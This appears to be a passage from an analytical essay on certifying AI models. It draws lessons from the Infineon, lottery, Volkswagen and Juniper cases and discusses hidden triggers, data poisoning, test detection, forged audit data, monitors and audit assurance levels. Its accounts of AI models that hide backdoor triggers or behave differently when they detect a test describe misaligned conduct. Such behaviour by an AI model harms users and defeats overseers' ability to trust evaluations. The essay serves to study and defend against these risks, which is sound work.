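where d is the long-term secret key, h is a digest of the message, r and s are the two halves of the signature, and N is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula and solve for d. Infineon's software found k⁻¹ through a series of divisions, and the time these took depended on the numbers involved. A probe held just above the chip picks up its electromagnetic signals, which show the timing.

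The basic equipment costs about €10,000. An attacker needs a few minutes with the opened device and then about a day of computing. Roche thinks more engineering could cut the computing to less than an hour. Infineon's chips had the flaw for more than 14 years, and in that time they went through about 80 evaluations at the two highest grades.

This fault had no trigger, because the timing varied in ordinary signatures. Every signature the evaluators measured contained the evidence, but more measurements wouldn't have helped anyone who wasn't looking at the step responsible. Roche found it after buying a cheap programmable smart card with a similar chip, on which he could choose the keys himself. He first attacked the main calculation in the signature, without success. Then he noticed that a later step took a different time on each run, which surprised him in such a sensitive operation.

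If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent 5% chance of noticing the leak, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been under 2%. So either each evaluation's chance was lower than 5%, or the evaluations were not independent. The second explanation seems to be at least part of the answer, because successive chips carried the same library, and evaluators who follow the same methods tend to overlook the same things.

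In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic had found a similar flaw in Infineon's certified chips. The chips generated RSA keys, another common kind, with a hidden regularity that let an attacker calculate some private keys from the public ones. The researchers called the flaw ROCA, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards because of it. Unlike the timing leak, ROCA was visible in the chips' ordinary output to anyone who collected and compared enough keys.

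After Roche's disclosure, Infineon patched its library. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already moved new devices to its own library. When Roche published, his company, NinjaLab, believed that the patch hadn't yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation, so for a while the certified version was the flawed one. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI later issued new certificates for three Infineon products with updated software and was still analysing others. When heise online asked how customers would find out, BSI answered that manufacturers inform their own customers where necessary. The owner of a finished product may be several companies further down the supply chain.

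### Lottery code that was honest on most evenings

The Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa body jointly owned by state lotteries, built computers that drew winning numbers for its members. Eddie Tipton, its information security director, wrote the software and used it to steal jackpots. *Criminal Complaint* (Freymiller, 2016), written by a Wisconsin state investigator, explains how the scheme worked.

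On a normal evening the computer took a reading from a Geiger counter, which measures background radiation, and an algorithm turned this starting number, or seed, into the winning numbers. Tipton's code first checked three conditions:

1. The day was number 147, 327 or 363 of the year, which outside leap years means 27 May, 23 November or 29 December.
2. It was a Wednesday or a Saturday.
3. It was after 8 p.m.

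If all three held, the code used seeds calculated from things Tipton knew, such as the name of the machine and the range of numbers in the game. According to Forgrave's *The man who cracked the lottery*, this cut the possible results of one Iowa draw from nearly 11 million to a few hundred. Tipton would set a test computer's clock to the time of the coming draw, run the program repeatedly, and write down the results.

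At most one such evening occurs each year. Someone who tested the altered program at a random moment would have had about a one in 2,600 chance of meeting all three conditions, and drawing a hundred million numbers in that session wouldn't have raised it much. But a tester who suspected that the date mattered could have found the fault easily. If the program could produce only 300 results on a rigged evening, 21 draws with the clock set to that evening would give even odds of seeing a repeat. An unaltered machine would need about 3,900 draws for the same odds. Running 50 draws for every evening of a year would take about 18,000 draws, which a computer can do quickly.

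It is unclear whether the laboratory ever had the altered program. Herb Delahanty, a consultant who examined Wisconsin's machines for the investigators, knew that the association sent code for outside verification before a new machine went into use. He compared the file on the machines with the original and found that they differed. Sophos, a security company, said two chunks of code had been added. Freymiller's complaint doesn't name the laboratory or describe its instructions. It establishes only that somebody verified a file and that the lotteries ran a different one. If the verified file was clean, the laboratory may have been right about everything it examined.

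Other work by such laboratories gives an idea of what they attest. GLI, a large gaming laboratory, wrote its *Certificate of Integrity* for an online gambling company. The certificate rests on statistical tests and an inspection of the source code, and it limits its findings to the software and hardware components that GLI examined. That statement would have been accurate for Tipton's machines, but a player would have learned very little about them from it. eCOGRA (2009) went further in a letter about the website RANDOM.ORG, writing that its evaluation "should hold true in every instance", although the evidence was a set of samples. Regulators' rules can also lead laboratories to focus on statistics. AGCO's *Random Number Generator (RNG)*, from the gambling regulator in Ontario, requires numbers to be unpredictable, but its specific tests concern frequencies, runs and correlations in the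 output. Tipton's numbers could have passed those tests on 364 days of the year.

Tipton's accomplice Robert Rhodes told investigators that Tipton had described compiling the program in front of a video camera while an outside auditor watched online, and still swapping in his own file, which had the same size and checksum as the genuine one. Rhodes spoke under an agreement with prosecutors, so his account should be treated with some caution, but it is technically plausible. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, usually to catch accidental damage. Someone who can edit the file can often make a simple checksum match, but nobody knows how to do that with a modern cryptographic hash.

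Nextgov's *Lottery IT Security Pro Accused of Rigging Equipment to Win $14.3 Million* reports the defence's claim that the draw computers in Iowa had no network connection and were kept in a locked, glass-walled room, on camera, which only two people could enter at a time. These measures protected the machines from outsiders, but Tipton had written the software. He was also present for some of the regular security audits in Wisconsin. A Maine Lottery employee later recognised his voice on a recording because Tipton had spent a week in the lottery's offices auditing its security.

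No audit or test exposed Tipton. In December 2010 he bought the winning ticket for a $16.5 million jackpot in Hot Lotto, one of the association's games, and lottery officials became suspicious when the claimant insisted on staying anonymous. Investigators released a shop's security video in 2014, and colleagues identified his voice. At the trial in 2015 the prosecution argued that he had used a self-deleting program on a USB stick, and the jury convicted him, but that theory was wrong. According to Midpage (2017), a summary of the appeal, someone had wiped the older draw machines, so investigators could not examine the code from 2010. Wisconsin had put its machines in locked storage, and when Delahanty reran four suspect draws on them, he got the same winning numbers.

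The Iowa Supreme Court dismissed the tampering charge because prosecutors had brought it too late (*State v. Tipton*, 2017, on Justia), but Tipton then pleaded guilty to a broader charge.

After firing Tipton, the association replaced the equipment and software for Hot Lotto and hired an outside company to audit its security. Fox Business' *Memo* reports that the audit alarmed the Iowa Lottery's own security chief, who recommended suspending four games. The lottery's chief executive kept them running because the auditor had found weaknesses but no sign that anyone was exploiting them. The lottery later stopped using generators that the association had built. According to Kiowa County Press' *Guilty Plea for Stealing Millions from Multi-State Lottery*, Colorado bought its generators from an independent supplier and had two gaming laboratories certify them. This separates the builder from the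 operator, but it helps against another substitution only if somebody also compares the installed file with the certified one.

### Cars that recognised the test

Before a company can sell a car model in the United States, it needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The certificate covers one group of vehicles for one model year and attests that they meet the emissions limits. Most of the evidence comes from tests the manufacturer runs itself, with the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. The manufacturer must also list every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part or software that changes how the emission controls work according to conditions such as speed or temperature.

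In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of leaving software off the list of emission control devices it had to submit for certification. The software, installed in diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect whether the car was being tested. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the software made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen later put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

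In the notation of the first section, q_test was close to zero and q_use close to one. The bad behaviour occurred throughout ordinary driving, so anybody who measured the exhaust on the road could have found it. Engineers at West Virginia University eventually did, though they weren't looking for a cheat. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hired them to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment in the boot. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, while a BMW generally kept to it.

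The researchers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found that they still exceeded the limit. The company admitted what it had done only when the regulators refused to approve its 2016 models, more than a year after the results came out.

The EPA argued that a certificate of conformity applies only to cars that match the description in the manufacturer's application, and that cars with undisclosed software didn't match. On that reading, the certificates had never covered the cars that people bought. The position is legally sound, but it didn't help the buyers, who had no way to check whether their cars matched.

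American and European regulators changed their tests after the scandal. Within days, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add driving conditions they couldn't predict. The European Union was already preparing a road test, and since September 2017 every new type of car has had to pass one, with portable equipment measuring the exhaust. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, but regulators have since tightened the allowance. European manufacturers also have to tell the approval authority how their software changes the emission controls under different conditions, and justify those changes.

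The road test also has limits, because its rules fix ranges for temperature, altitude and trip length, and software can respond to any of these. Volkswagen's repair update, for example, removed the test detection from European cars but kept one of the main emission controls fully effective only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this temperature-dependent control was also a prohibited "defeat device", the legal term for software or equipment that weakens emission controls in normal driving.

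An inspector with the engine software and a description of the defeat device could have found it without a road test. Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, worked out how the code recognised a test, then scanned about 900 versions of engine software for similar routines. They found a potential defeat device in more than 400. However, they knew what to look for because the cheating had already been exposed.

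### Firewalls and a changed constant

Juniper Networks sold firewalls that ran the ScreenOS operating system and encrypted the traffic between a company's offices. In December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS. One change let anyone log in with a particular password, which the intruder had disguised as a line of debugging text. Random testing had no realistic chance of finding this password, as with the 12-character password in the coding assistant.

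The other change was to a single constant. ScreenOS created secret keys using a random number generator called Dual EC, which depends on two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Whoever chooses the second point can do so in a way that lets them predict all later output from a short stretch of it, while the numbers look random to everyone else. The intruder replaced Juniper's second point with another, so someone who knew the secret behind the new point could record encrypted traffic and read it.

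Juniper had said in 2013 that its use of Dual EC was safe because ScreenOS passed the output through a second, conventional generator, ANSI X9.31. Checkoway and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, found that the second generator never ran. Two routines shared a loop counter, which had already reached its final value when the program got to the X9.31 step, so the program skipped that step. The error dated from 2008, several years before the intruder changed the constant.

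ScreenOS firewalls held certificates under Common Criteria and under FIPS 140-2, an American and Canadian government standard for cryptographic products. Juniper's FIPS documents listed X9.31 as the random number generator and didn't list Dual EC. Under FIPS 140-2, a laboratory tests an algorithm by giving it known inputs and comparing the results with the correct answers. The X9.31 code was correct, so it could pass such a test, but the test doesn't establish that the finished product uses that code.

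Both kinds of certificate also apply to named versions of the software. The intruder's changes appeared in maintenance releases from 2012 onwards, so a customer who updated from a certified version to fix bugs would have been running code the certificate didn't cover. A customer who didn't update would have kept the known bugs and the 2008 error. Juniper removed the intruder's code in December 2015 and announced a few weeks later that it would replace both generators.

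### Sorting the failures

Two smaller gambling cases show different kinds of failure. In 2007 Tennessee's lottery switched from numbered balls to a computer, and a mistyped letter in the program stopped it from drawing numbers with a repeated digit, such as 969. A laboratory had checked the mechanism for test draws but not the program for live ones, and said that its contract didn't require it to. The lottery paid more than $760,000 in refunds. The Game King, a popular American video poker machine, had a payout fault for seven years from 2002 that laboratory testing and a review of the source code had both missed.

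| What went wrong | Cases | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The examination left out the faulty part | Juniper's random numbers, Tennessee's live draws | Testing the complete product as customers use it |
| The tests never met the condition | The Game King, Juniper's password | Varying the conditions systematically, if they are few |
| The product recognised the test | Volkswagen | Measuring it in ordinary use |
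| The product in use was not the one examined | Hot Lotto, Juniper's later releases | Comparing cryptographic hashes of the installed software |
| The examiners did not make the decisive measurement | Infineon's timing leak | Independent researchers with other methods |

Everything in the left-hand column can happen to an AI model, but the remedies carry over unevenly.

A narrow scope is the easiest failure to repeat. Suppose the certifier of the coding assistant runs the 3,000 tasks through the developer's plain interface, while customers use the assistant inside an editor where it can also search the web and run commands. The certifier has tested something like Tennessee's practice draw. The certifier can at least avoid this failure by asking for the complete product and refusing to describe anything else.

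A cryptographic hash would reveal a substituted file of weights, but customers of a commercial assistant send requests to a service, whose behaviour also depends on standing instructions, filters and perhaps a program that decides which of several models will answer. The company can change any of these in an afternoon. Customers can't take the hash of a service, so somebody independent would have to compare the running system with the certified one, on the machines that serve customers, more than once. In Wisconsin, Tipton could have made this comparison for the lottery, but he wasn't independent.

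Having the regulator's own staff make the comparison is not enough either. Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's gambling regulator in the early 1990s, altered slot machines so that they paid out when someone inserted coins in a particular sequence.

Some AI models can already detect staged tests, as Volkswagen's software did. A road test works because the car's software has little to distinguish it from any other drive. The closest equivalent for an assistant is to grade a sample of real requests after release, or to replay real requests before release, as OpenAI does. The duty to disclose conditional controls is harder to apply to AI. A developer can list the conditions it built in deliberately, such as filters that apply only to certain topics or settings that differ by country. Such a list would be useful, and a false one would give a regulator the same sort of case that the EPA had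 against Volkswagen. But Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did, whereas an AI developer may not know that training has taught its model to behave differently under some condition, and so couldn't disclose it.

Checking every possible condition worked in the lottery calculation because a year has only 365 evenings. A certifier should do the same for the assistant's date setting, since it takes little effort and would have a good chance of catching a crude date trigger like the one in *SilentCall*. This method doesn't work for the wording of requests, because there is no complete list of wordings to check.

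People investigating an AI failure would probably be worse off than the investigators in Wisconsin. Analysts there described Tipton's code in 21 lines of near-English that covered every evening it would operate. Investigators of a coding assistant can save the weights and rerun the request that went wrong, and may well see the bad behaviour again, but they have no equivalent lines to read. They would have one example of the trigger and would have to work out the rest by experiment. If the company has already replaced that version and kept no copy, they won't have even that, much like the prosecutors in Iowa.

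Infineon's leak suggests a more ordinary mistake, in which the assistant's certifier grades the code in all 3,000 answers without checking what the assistant sent over the network while writing it. A fault in that traffic could be present in every task, and the zero-failure bound would still be one in a thousand. The 80 evaluations are also a reason to be careful when counting certificates. Many companies build assistants on the same few models, so if 80 of those assistants pass similar tests, a buyer has much less evidence than 80 independent passes would provide.

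### Are famous failures a fair sample?

People know about these four cases because the certificates failed. Thousands of other certified products have caused no scandal, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often certification goes wrong.

The sec-certs project at Masaryk University, home of the researchers who found ROCA, has tried to study all Common Criteria certificates. It collects their public documents and uses software to match the certified products with entries in the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. Some of the security requirements in the certificates are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is mild evidence in favour of certification, since such a pattern would be surprising if certification had no bearing on security.

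This evidence falls well short of proving that certification prevents vulnerabilities. A manufacturer that accepts demanding requirements may be more careful anyway. The number of known vulnerabilities also depends on how many people look for them, and far more people can examine an ordinary program than can probe a smart card. The project compares certified products only with one another. To find out what certification prevents, we would need to compare them with similar uncertified products, and few high-security chips are uncertified.

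The failure rate also depends on whether one counts faults or affected certificates. In a related study, the Masaryk group counted 5,394 certificates and found that at least a tenth of the certified products rely on a dozen components. Infineon's leak is one fault, but it passed through about 80 evaluations undetected, which would be roughly 1.5% of that total.

Most of what certification prevents never becomes public, because when a laboratory finds a weakness during an evaluation, the manufacturer fixes it before the sale and neither has much reason to publish. The cases do contain some indirect evidence that certification helps. Roche is a professional at breaking these chips and needed two years, and his attempts on the main signing calculation failed. His eventual attack requires physical possession of the key, and he still recommends using an affected YubiKey over having none. Evaluation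 probably deserves some of the credit for that, as does good design. In the lottery case, outside verification didn't stop Tipton, but it later gave Delahanty a reference copy to compare with the file on the machines, without which tampering would have been harder to show.

The objection is right about ordinary faults. A certificate from a competent laboratory seems to make them rarer, or at least harder to exploit, and a buyer would be foolish to ignore it because of the Volkswagen case.

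For hidden triggers, the selection also works in the other direction, because the public record contains only those that somebody found, often with a lot of luck. *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (Culler, 2017), a lottery player's lawsuit against the association, lists a November 2005 Colorado draw, won by Tipton's brother, as the earliest rigged one. Investigators made the connection only about ten years later, when a stranger who had read about the trial phoned the prosecutor. There would have been no trial if Tipton's associates had found a less suspicious way to claim the $16.5 million. The vulnerability databases have the same gap. They can show that certified products have fewer known faults, but they miss a backdoor that its owner uses rarely and carefully.

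## Can certifying the process stand in for certifying the result?

A certifier who can't observe a rare behaviour can instead examine how the developer made the model. Aviation regulators have worked this way for decades. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) describes DO-178B, a set of guidelines for aircraft software that lists 28 objectives for its second-lowest grade of software and 66 for its highest. The objectives mainly concern methods for getting the code right. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) notes that the guidelines don't require an estimate of how often the software will fail.

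For an AI model with a possible hidden behaviour, the argument for process claims has four premises:

1. Tests before release can't sample the behaviour.
2. The steps that would create it leave records.
3. An outsider can check those records.
4. Checking them lowers the chance that the behaviour exists.

The first premise holds for a trigger that occurs once in 50 million requests. It is weaker for a model that misbehaves whenever it doesn't suspect a test, because a company can look for that misbehaviour after release by grading real requests. Process evidence matters most when the behaviour is rare in use as well as in testing, or when a single occurrence would do serious damage.

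Whether the steps that produced a behaviour leave records depends on how it arose. Someone who plants a backdoor has to add training examples, edit the weights or alter the training program, and a careful company logs all such changes. An accidental behaviour comes from ordinary data and ordinary training, so the records show nothing unusual. An investigator who already knew the trigger might trace the behaviour to particular examples, but a certifier reading the same records beforehand would have no reason to single them out. Process claims are therefore much better suited to sabotage than to accidents.

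### Records a certifier could ask for

A certifier would want to know where the training data came from and whether anyone changed it afterwards. The answer has to be almost complete, because Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, and the number hardly grew with the size of the model. Suppose the coding assistant learned from a billion documents and the company can show the origin of 99.9999% of them. That leaves 1,000 documents of unknown origin, four times as many as the attacker needed.

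Reading a sample of the data doesn't solve this. A random sample of a million documents would have only a 22% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones, and a 95% chance would take about 12 million. The reader would then have to recognise the poisoned document. Lamerton and Roger's screening found harmful conversations when they made up at least one in 32, whereas the poisoned documents here are one in four million. The backdoor in Souly and colleagues' main experiments only made the model write gibberish, and one that inserts working security holes might need more examples. Records of origin are still useful because they show which sources any stranger can edit, such as public code, and which only employees can reach, so the certifier can concentrate on the first group.

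Training logs record the order of the data, the settings, the random numbers and periodic copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A certifier can rerun the training from one checkpoint and see whether it arrives at the next. If someone edited the weights between the two, the rerun won't match. But if the log covers 10,000 intervals between checkpoints and someone tampered with one, rerunning 100 at random takes 1% of the original computation and has a 1% chance of including it. The check also misses poisoned documents that are in the log, because the rerun reproduces their effect.

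The match can't be exact either, because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the certifier has to allow some tolerance. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how a dishonest company might exploit this. The company looks for other data that would have changed the weights in almost the same way as the data it trained on and wants to hide. If the difference is within the tolerance, the company can log the substitute and claim that it never used the original.

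Access records list who could change the data, the training program and the weights, and who did. They are of little use if the people they cover can edit them or mislead the auditor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) announces an indictment with a similar allegation, that a manager at a Virginia contractor misled federal agencies about the security of a cloud platform the US Army used and obstructed federal audits.

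All these records concern one set of weights, so the certifier also has to establish that customers are getting those weights. If no independent party can compare hashes on the machines that serve customers, the certifier could send the same prompts to the running system and the examined model and compare the answers statistically. This would probably expose a switch to a cheaper model, but not a switch to a copy with a backdoor. The company would have to supply cryptographic proof to rule that out.

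### Cryptographic certification and forged data

Cryptographers have designed certificates that don't require anyone to trust the company's records. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to know that the model is accurate, but the insurer wants to keep the model secret.

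1. The insurer publishes a commitment, a string calculated from the model. It reveals nothing about the model, but the insurer can't later pass off a different model as the one behind it.
2. The insurer gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model is accurate on the auditor's data. Such a proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
3. After release, each decision comes with a proof that the committed model produced it.

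In principle, this solves the substitution problem for a service. Such a scheme would have made both Tipton's swap and Volkswagen's undisclosed software much harder. But the proofs take so much computation that supplying one with every answer from a large language model would be very expensive.

The insurer can cheat if it sees the auditor's data before committing to a model. It can build a training set around those examples and train on it in the normal way, producing a model that is right on the auditor's examples and wrong almost everywhere else. In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data from the same distribution, yet every proof was valid. Checking the training procedure wouldn't have helped, since the insurer followed it correctly. The forged data can also pass standard statistical comparisons with the audit data. Luck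 and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found three vulnerable. Another three would be vulnerable if auditors used public data, as the schemes' designers seem to expect.

One of the attacks targets a scheme that certifies only the training process. It attests that a company trained its model by a procedure that adds enough random noise to hide any individual's data. The procedure assumes that each person's record appears once. A company that includes many copies of someone's record can follow the procedure correctly, prove that it did, and still produce a model that gives that person far weaker privacy than the certificate implies.

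The remedy is to draw new test data for each audit, and only after the company has committed. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes under these conditions also has the certified property on fresh data from the same distribution, up to a small error. For the coding assistant, this would make the 3,000-task result more trustworthy, but the bound would be the same, and an assistant with a rare trigger could still easily meet it.

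### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 cover

The process documents that AI companies commonly show to buyers rest on much more ordinary evidence. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certifier checks that the organisation has such a system, follows it and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate covers the organisation's activities within a stated scope. It doesn't certify any model, and the standard sets no maximum failure rate. The coding assistant's developer could hold the certificate even if the assistant had a backdoor, as long as the developer had assessed the risk of backdoors and followed its own plan for dealing with them.

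SOC 2 is an American type of report on a service company's controls, which are the measures it takes to protect its systems and its customers' data. An independent accountant writes it under rules from the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. It is an attestation report, and a Journal of Accountancy podcast with an AICPA vice president explains why it is not a certification, although companies often advertise it as one. There are two types:

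| | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered | One date | A period, usually several months to a year |
| Accountant's opinion | The controls are suitably designed | The controls are suitably designed and worked throughout the period |
| Example: two people must approve every change to the weights | The rule exists and would work if people followed it | A sample of changes all had two approvals |

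Type II is much better evidence, but it brings back the sampling problem. One unapproved change is enough to insert a backdoor. If staff changed the weights or training files 400 times during the period and the accountant checks 25 of those changes, the accountant has a 94% chance of missing a single unapproved one.

### A dispute over reports without the work

Both documents also depend on somebody doing the checking. The best-known recent accusation that nobody did concerns Delve, an American company that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and similar documents quickly. In March 2026 an anonymous former client, writing as DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company drafted auditors' conclusions before any independent review and gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to DeepDelver, the client's public security page was complete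 before the client had done any work, and it listed a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired specialists) that nobody had carried out. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

Delve denies producing fake evidence. It attributes the similarities to the standard sets of controls that many companies adopt, and says its customers use independent auditors. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) quotes the founders calling the posts a "coordinated smear campaign". The article also reports that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, quietly removed the company from its directory. The accusations are detailed, but they don't establish that any particular report was false.

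Delve has a point about templates, because two companies with the same controls will need similar descriptions of them. It is harder to see why two different companies would have the same risks, or need the same tests on the same number of items. The AICPA makes roughly the same distinction. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which names no company, explains that engagements with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. A copied report can look good on its own, and since May 2026 the AICPA has advised people who review accountants' work that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they suspect a problem, they may compare about five files from different partners.

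LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, suffered a malware incident during the Delve dispute. TechInformed reports that LiteLLM had advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and certification under ISO 27001, a standard for information security management, on its website. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, chief executive Dholakia then announced that the company would redo both with Vanta, a compliance firm, and look for independent auditors. *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* confirms that the new SOC 2 report is finished. None of this shows that a better audit would have stopped the malware, since a SOC 2 report is no guarantee against it.

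A company can repeat an audit of its current controls, and Delve offered its customers free re-audits. Missing evidence about training is much harder to replace. If nobody recorded who changed the coding assistant's data a year ago, a new auditor can't recover that information, and the company would have to retrain the model to get a complete record. A certifier who wants to rely on process evidence therefore needs an agreement with the developer before training begins.

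### How far should good records change a belief?

Suppose the certifier starts out 90% sure that the coding assistant has no hidden behaviour, and divides the remaining 10% into 5% for accidents, 3% for poisoning by outsiders and 2% for sabotage by an insider. The certifier then reviews the assistant's records, which are genuine, and finds nothing wrong. If the review would have caught 80% of poisonings and half of insider sabotage, but no accidents, the certifier should now be about 93% sure. A review that would have caught all poisoning and sabotage would raise this only to about 95%, because an accident would still be possible. These figures are invented, but they suggest why process evidence is worth having, since the 3,000 clean tasks hardly moved the same 90% belief when the trigger was one in 50 million.

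The calculation depends heavily on the starting belief, and the obvious place to get one is the developer's history. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method of making software that has succeeded every time so far. They treat each project as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume an observer who has no idea at first what that chance is. After n successes in n projects, the observer should expect the next one to succeed with probability

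(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%. Reaching 99% requires 98 successes without a failure, which would take more than 24 years for a developer that released four models a year.

Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. An AI developer often changes the data, model size and training methods all at once. The formula also requires the observer to know which projects succeeded, but a developer with ten earlier models can report only that nobody has found a hidden behaviour in them. If such a behaviour would go undiscovered half the time, the adjusted formula gives an 83% chance that the next model has none. If it would go undiscovered nine times in ten, the chance is 59%, not far above the observer's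 starting 50%.

Bertolino and Strigini call these percentages probabilities of perfection. Each is the probability that the program will never fail, however long it runs, not the rate at which it fails. The claim can be limited to one kind of failure. For example, somebody might believe that the coding assistant never uploads a customer's passwords, even though nobody would believe that it never writes a bug.

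Rushby, who credits the idea to Bev Littlewood, uses it to explain the aircraft guidelines. Moving up one grade from Level C to Level B adds eight objectives, and regulators associate it with a drop in the tolerable failure rate from about one in 100,000 to one in ten million. It is much easier to believe that eight extra tasks raise the chance that the software has no fault at all than that they divide its failure rate by 100. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same job using the same methods. The probability of perfection is the share of those programs that would never fail.

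This changes the arithmetic over long periods. Let P be the probability of perfection and θ the chance that an imperfect program fails on any one request. The probability of getting through T requests without a failure is

P + (1 − P)(1 − θ)^T.

The second part shrinks towards zero as T grows, but P does not change. If P is 90%, the assistant has at least a 90% chance of avoiding that kind of failure for a year, or for ten years. To support the same confidence for one year by testing alone, the certifier would have to show a failure rate below about one in 35 billion. That would take about 104 billion tests without a failure, equal to 28 years of the assistant's traffic.

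A 90% belief in perfection can therefore support claims that no feasible test could, but somebody has to justify that figure. Bertolino and Strigini consider it plausible for an extremely simple program that has been checked very carefully. They also consider it plausible for the absence of one specific kind of failure, if a formal proof rules that failure out or the program can cause it in only a few well-understood ways. A large language model fits none of these descriptions. Bertolino and Strigini add that, even for conventional software, almost no data existed on how often careful methods leave a fault behind. To gather such data for AI, researchers would need cases where a model's complete training records are available and it is known whether the model has hidden behaviour. Model organisms could supply some of these cases, if researchers planted the behaviours through a realistic company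 process and asked auditors to find them from the records.

### Putting the two kinds of evidence together

Even a well-founded belief that a program is perfect gives no information about how bad the program is if it turns out to be imperfect. Bertolino and Strigini mention the Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance system went through a demanding development process but still had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission and that one realistic test would have revealed.

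Suppose the certifier accepts, from ten earlier projects, an 11/12 probability that the coding assistant is perfect. If the only alternative is an assistant that fails once in a thousand requests, 3,000 clean tasks raise the certifier's confidence from 92% to about 99.6%. If the alternative is an assistant that fails on a trigger occurring once in 50 million requests, the confidence stays at 92%. The tests nearly rule out the common fault, but confidence that the rare one is absent still comes entirely from evidence about the process. Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude that, for conventional software, an observer with both kinds of evidence should be more confident than one with either alone, but not dramatically so.

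The combination is much stronger when the process claim is about a small program that monitors a large one. Rushby describes aircraft systems in which a complex channel does the work and a much simpler monitor checks for dangerous actions and intervenes. In general, engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two channels, since the same difficult situation may make both fail. But they can multiply the complex channel's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, because a perfect monitor works in difficult situations too.

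The coding assistant could have a monitor that blocks every attempt to delete files outside the customer's project. The 3,000 clean tasks are evidence that such attempts occur in at most about one in a thousand requests. If careful verification supports a one in a thousand chance that the monitor has a fault, the chance that a randomly chosen request ends in a forbidden deletion is about one in a million at most. This figure averages over whether the monitor has a fault. It very probably has none, in which case the true rate is zero, but if it does, the rate could be as high as one in a thousand. A monitor without faults blocks the deletion whatever triggered it, even a password that nobody will ever find by testing.

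Rushby warns that the main danger in such verification is a rule that doesn't mean what its author intended. Someone might forbid deletion and forget that an assistant can also destroy a file by overwriting it. Engineers can reduce that danger by trying to prove statements that should follow from the rule, and statements that shouldn't. But they have to be able to write the rule down first, and nobody can yet do that for security holes. For those, the certifier has only the training records and whatever the auditors can find in the model.

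## What do the AI audit schemes of 2026 attest?

Before 2026, no American state required the companies that build the most capable AI models to have an outside audit. That year, Illinois passed a law that requires one, six companies promised the White House they would hire external auditors, and a large group of researchers proposed a scale for grading such audits. If a buyer hears that the coding assistant's developer "has had an independent audit," that could refer to any of these schemes, and the auditor's statement means something different under each.

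### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors have secure access to confidential information. The audit covers the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. The four categories of risk are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction. A trigger in the coding assistant would come under unintended behaviour, and also under information security if an intruder had planted it.

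The AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mainly about one system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, fewer company statements, a wider view of the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
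| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose the coding assistant's certifier works at AAL-1. The developer provides its own test results, and the certifier adds the 3,000 tasks and signs a conclusion about that one system. If the developer has left out a bad result, the certifier will probably not notice, so the conclusion can't rule out deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, the certifier might compare the developer's account with training records and staff interviews, which would make a false account harder to maintain.

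The scale mostly measures how hard it would be for a company to fool its auditor. That would have been the right measure for Volkswagen, but an AI developer that doesn't know about a trigger isn't deceiving anybody. In the previous section's invented figures, accidents and poisoning by outsiders made up 8 of the certifier's 10 percentage points of doubt about the assistant. Even at AAL-4, proof of the developer's honesty would not reduce those 8 points unless the extra access also helped the auditor find the behaviour.

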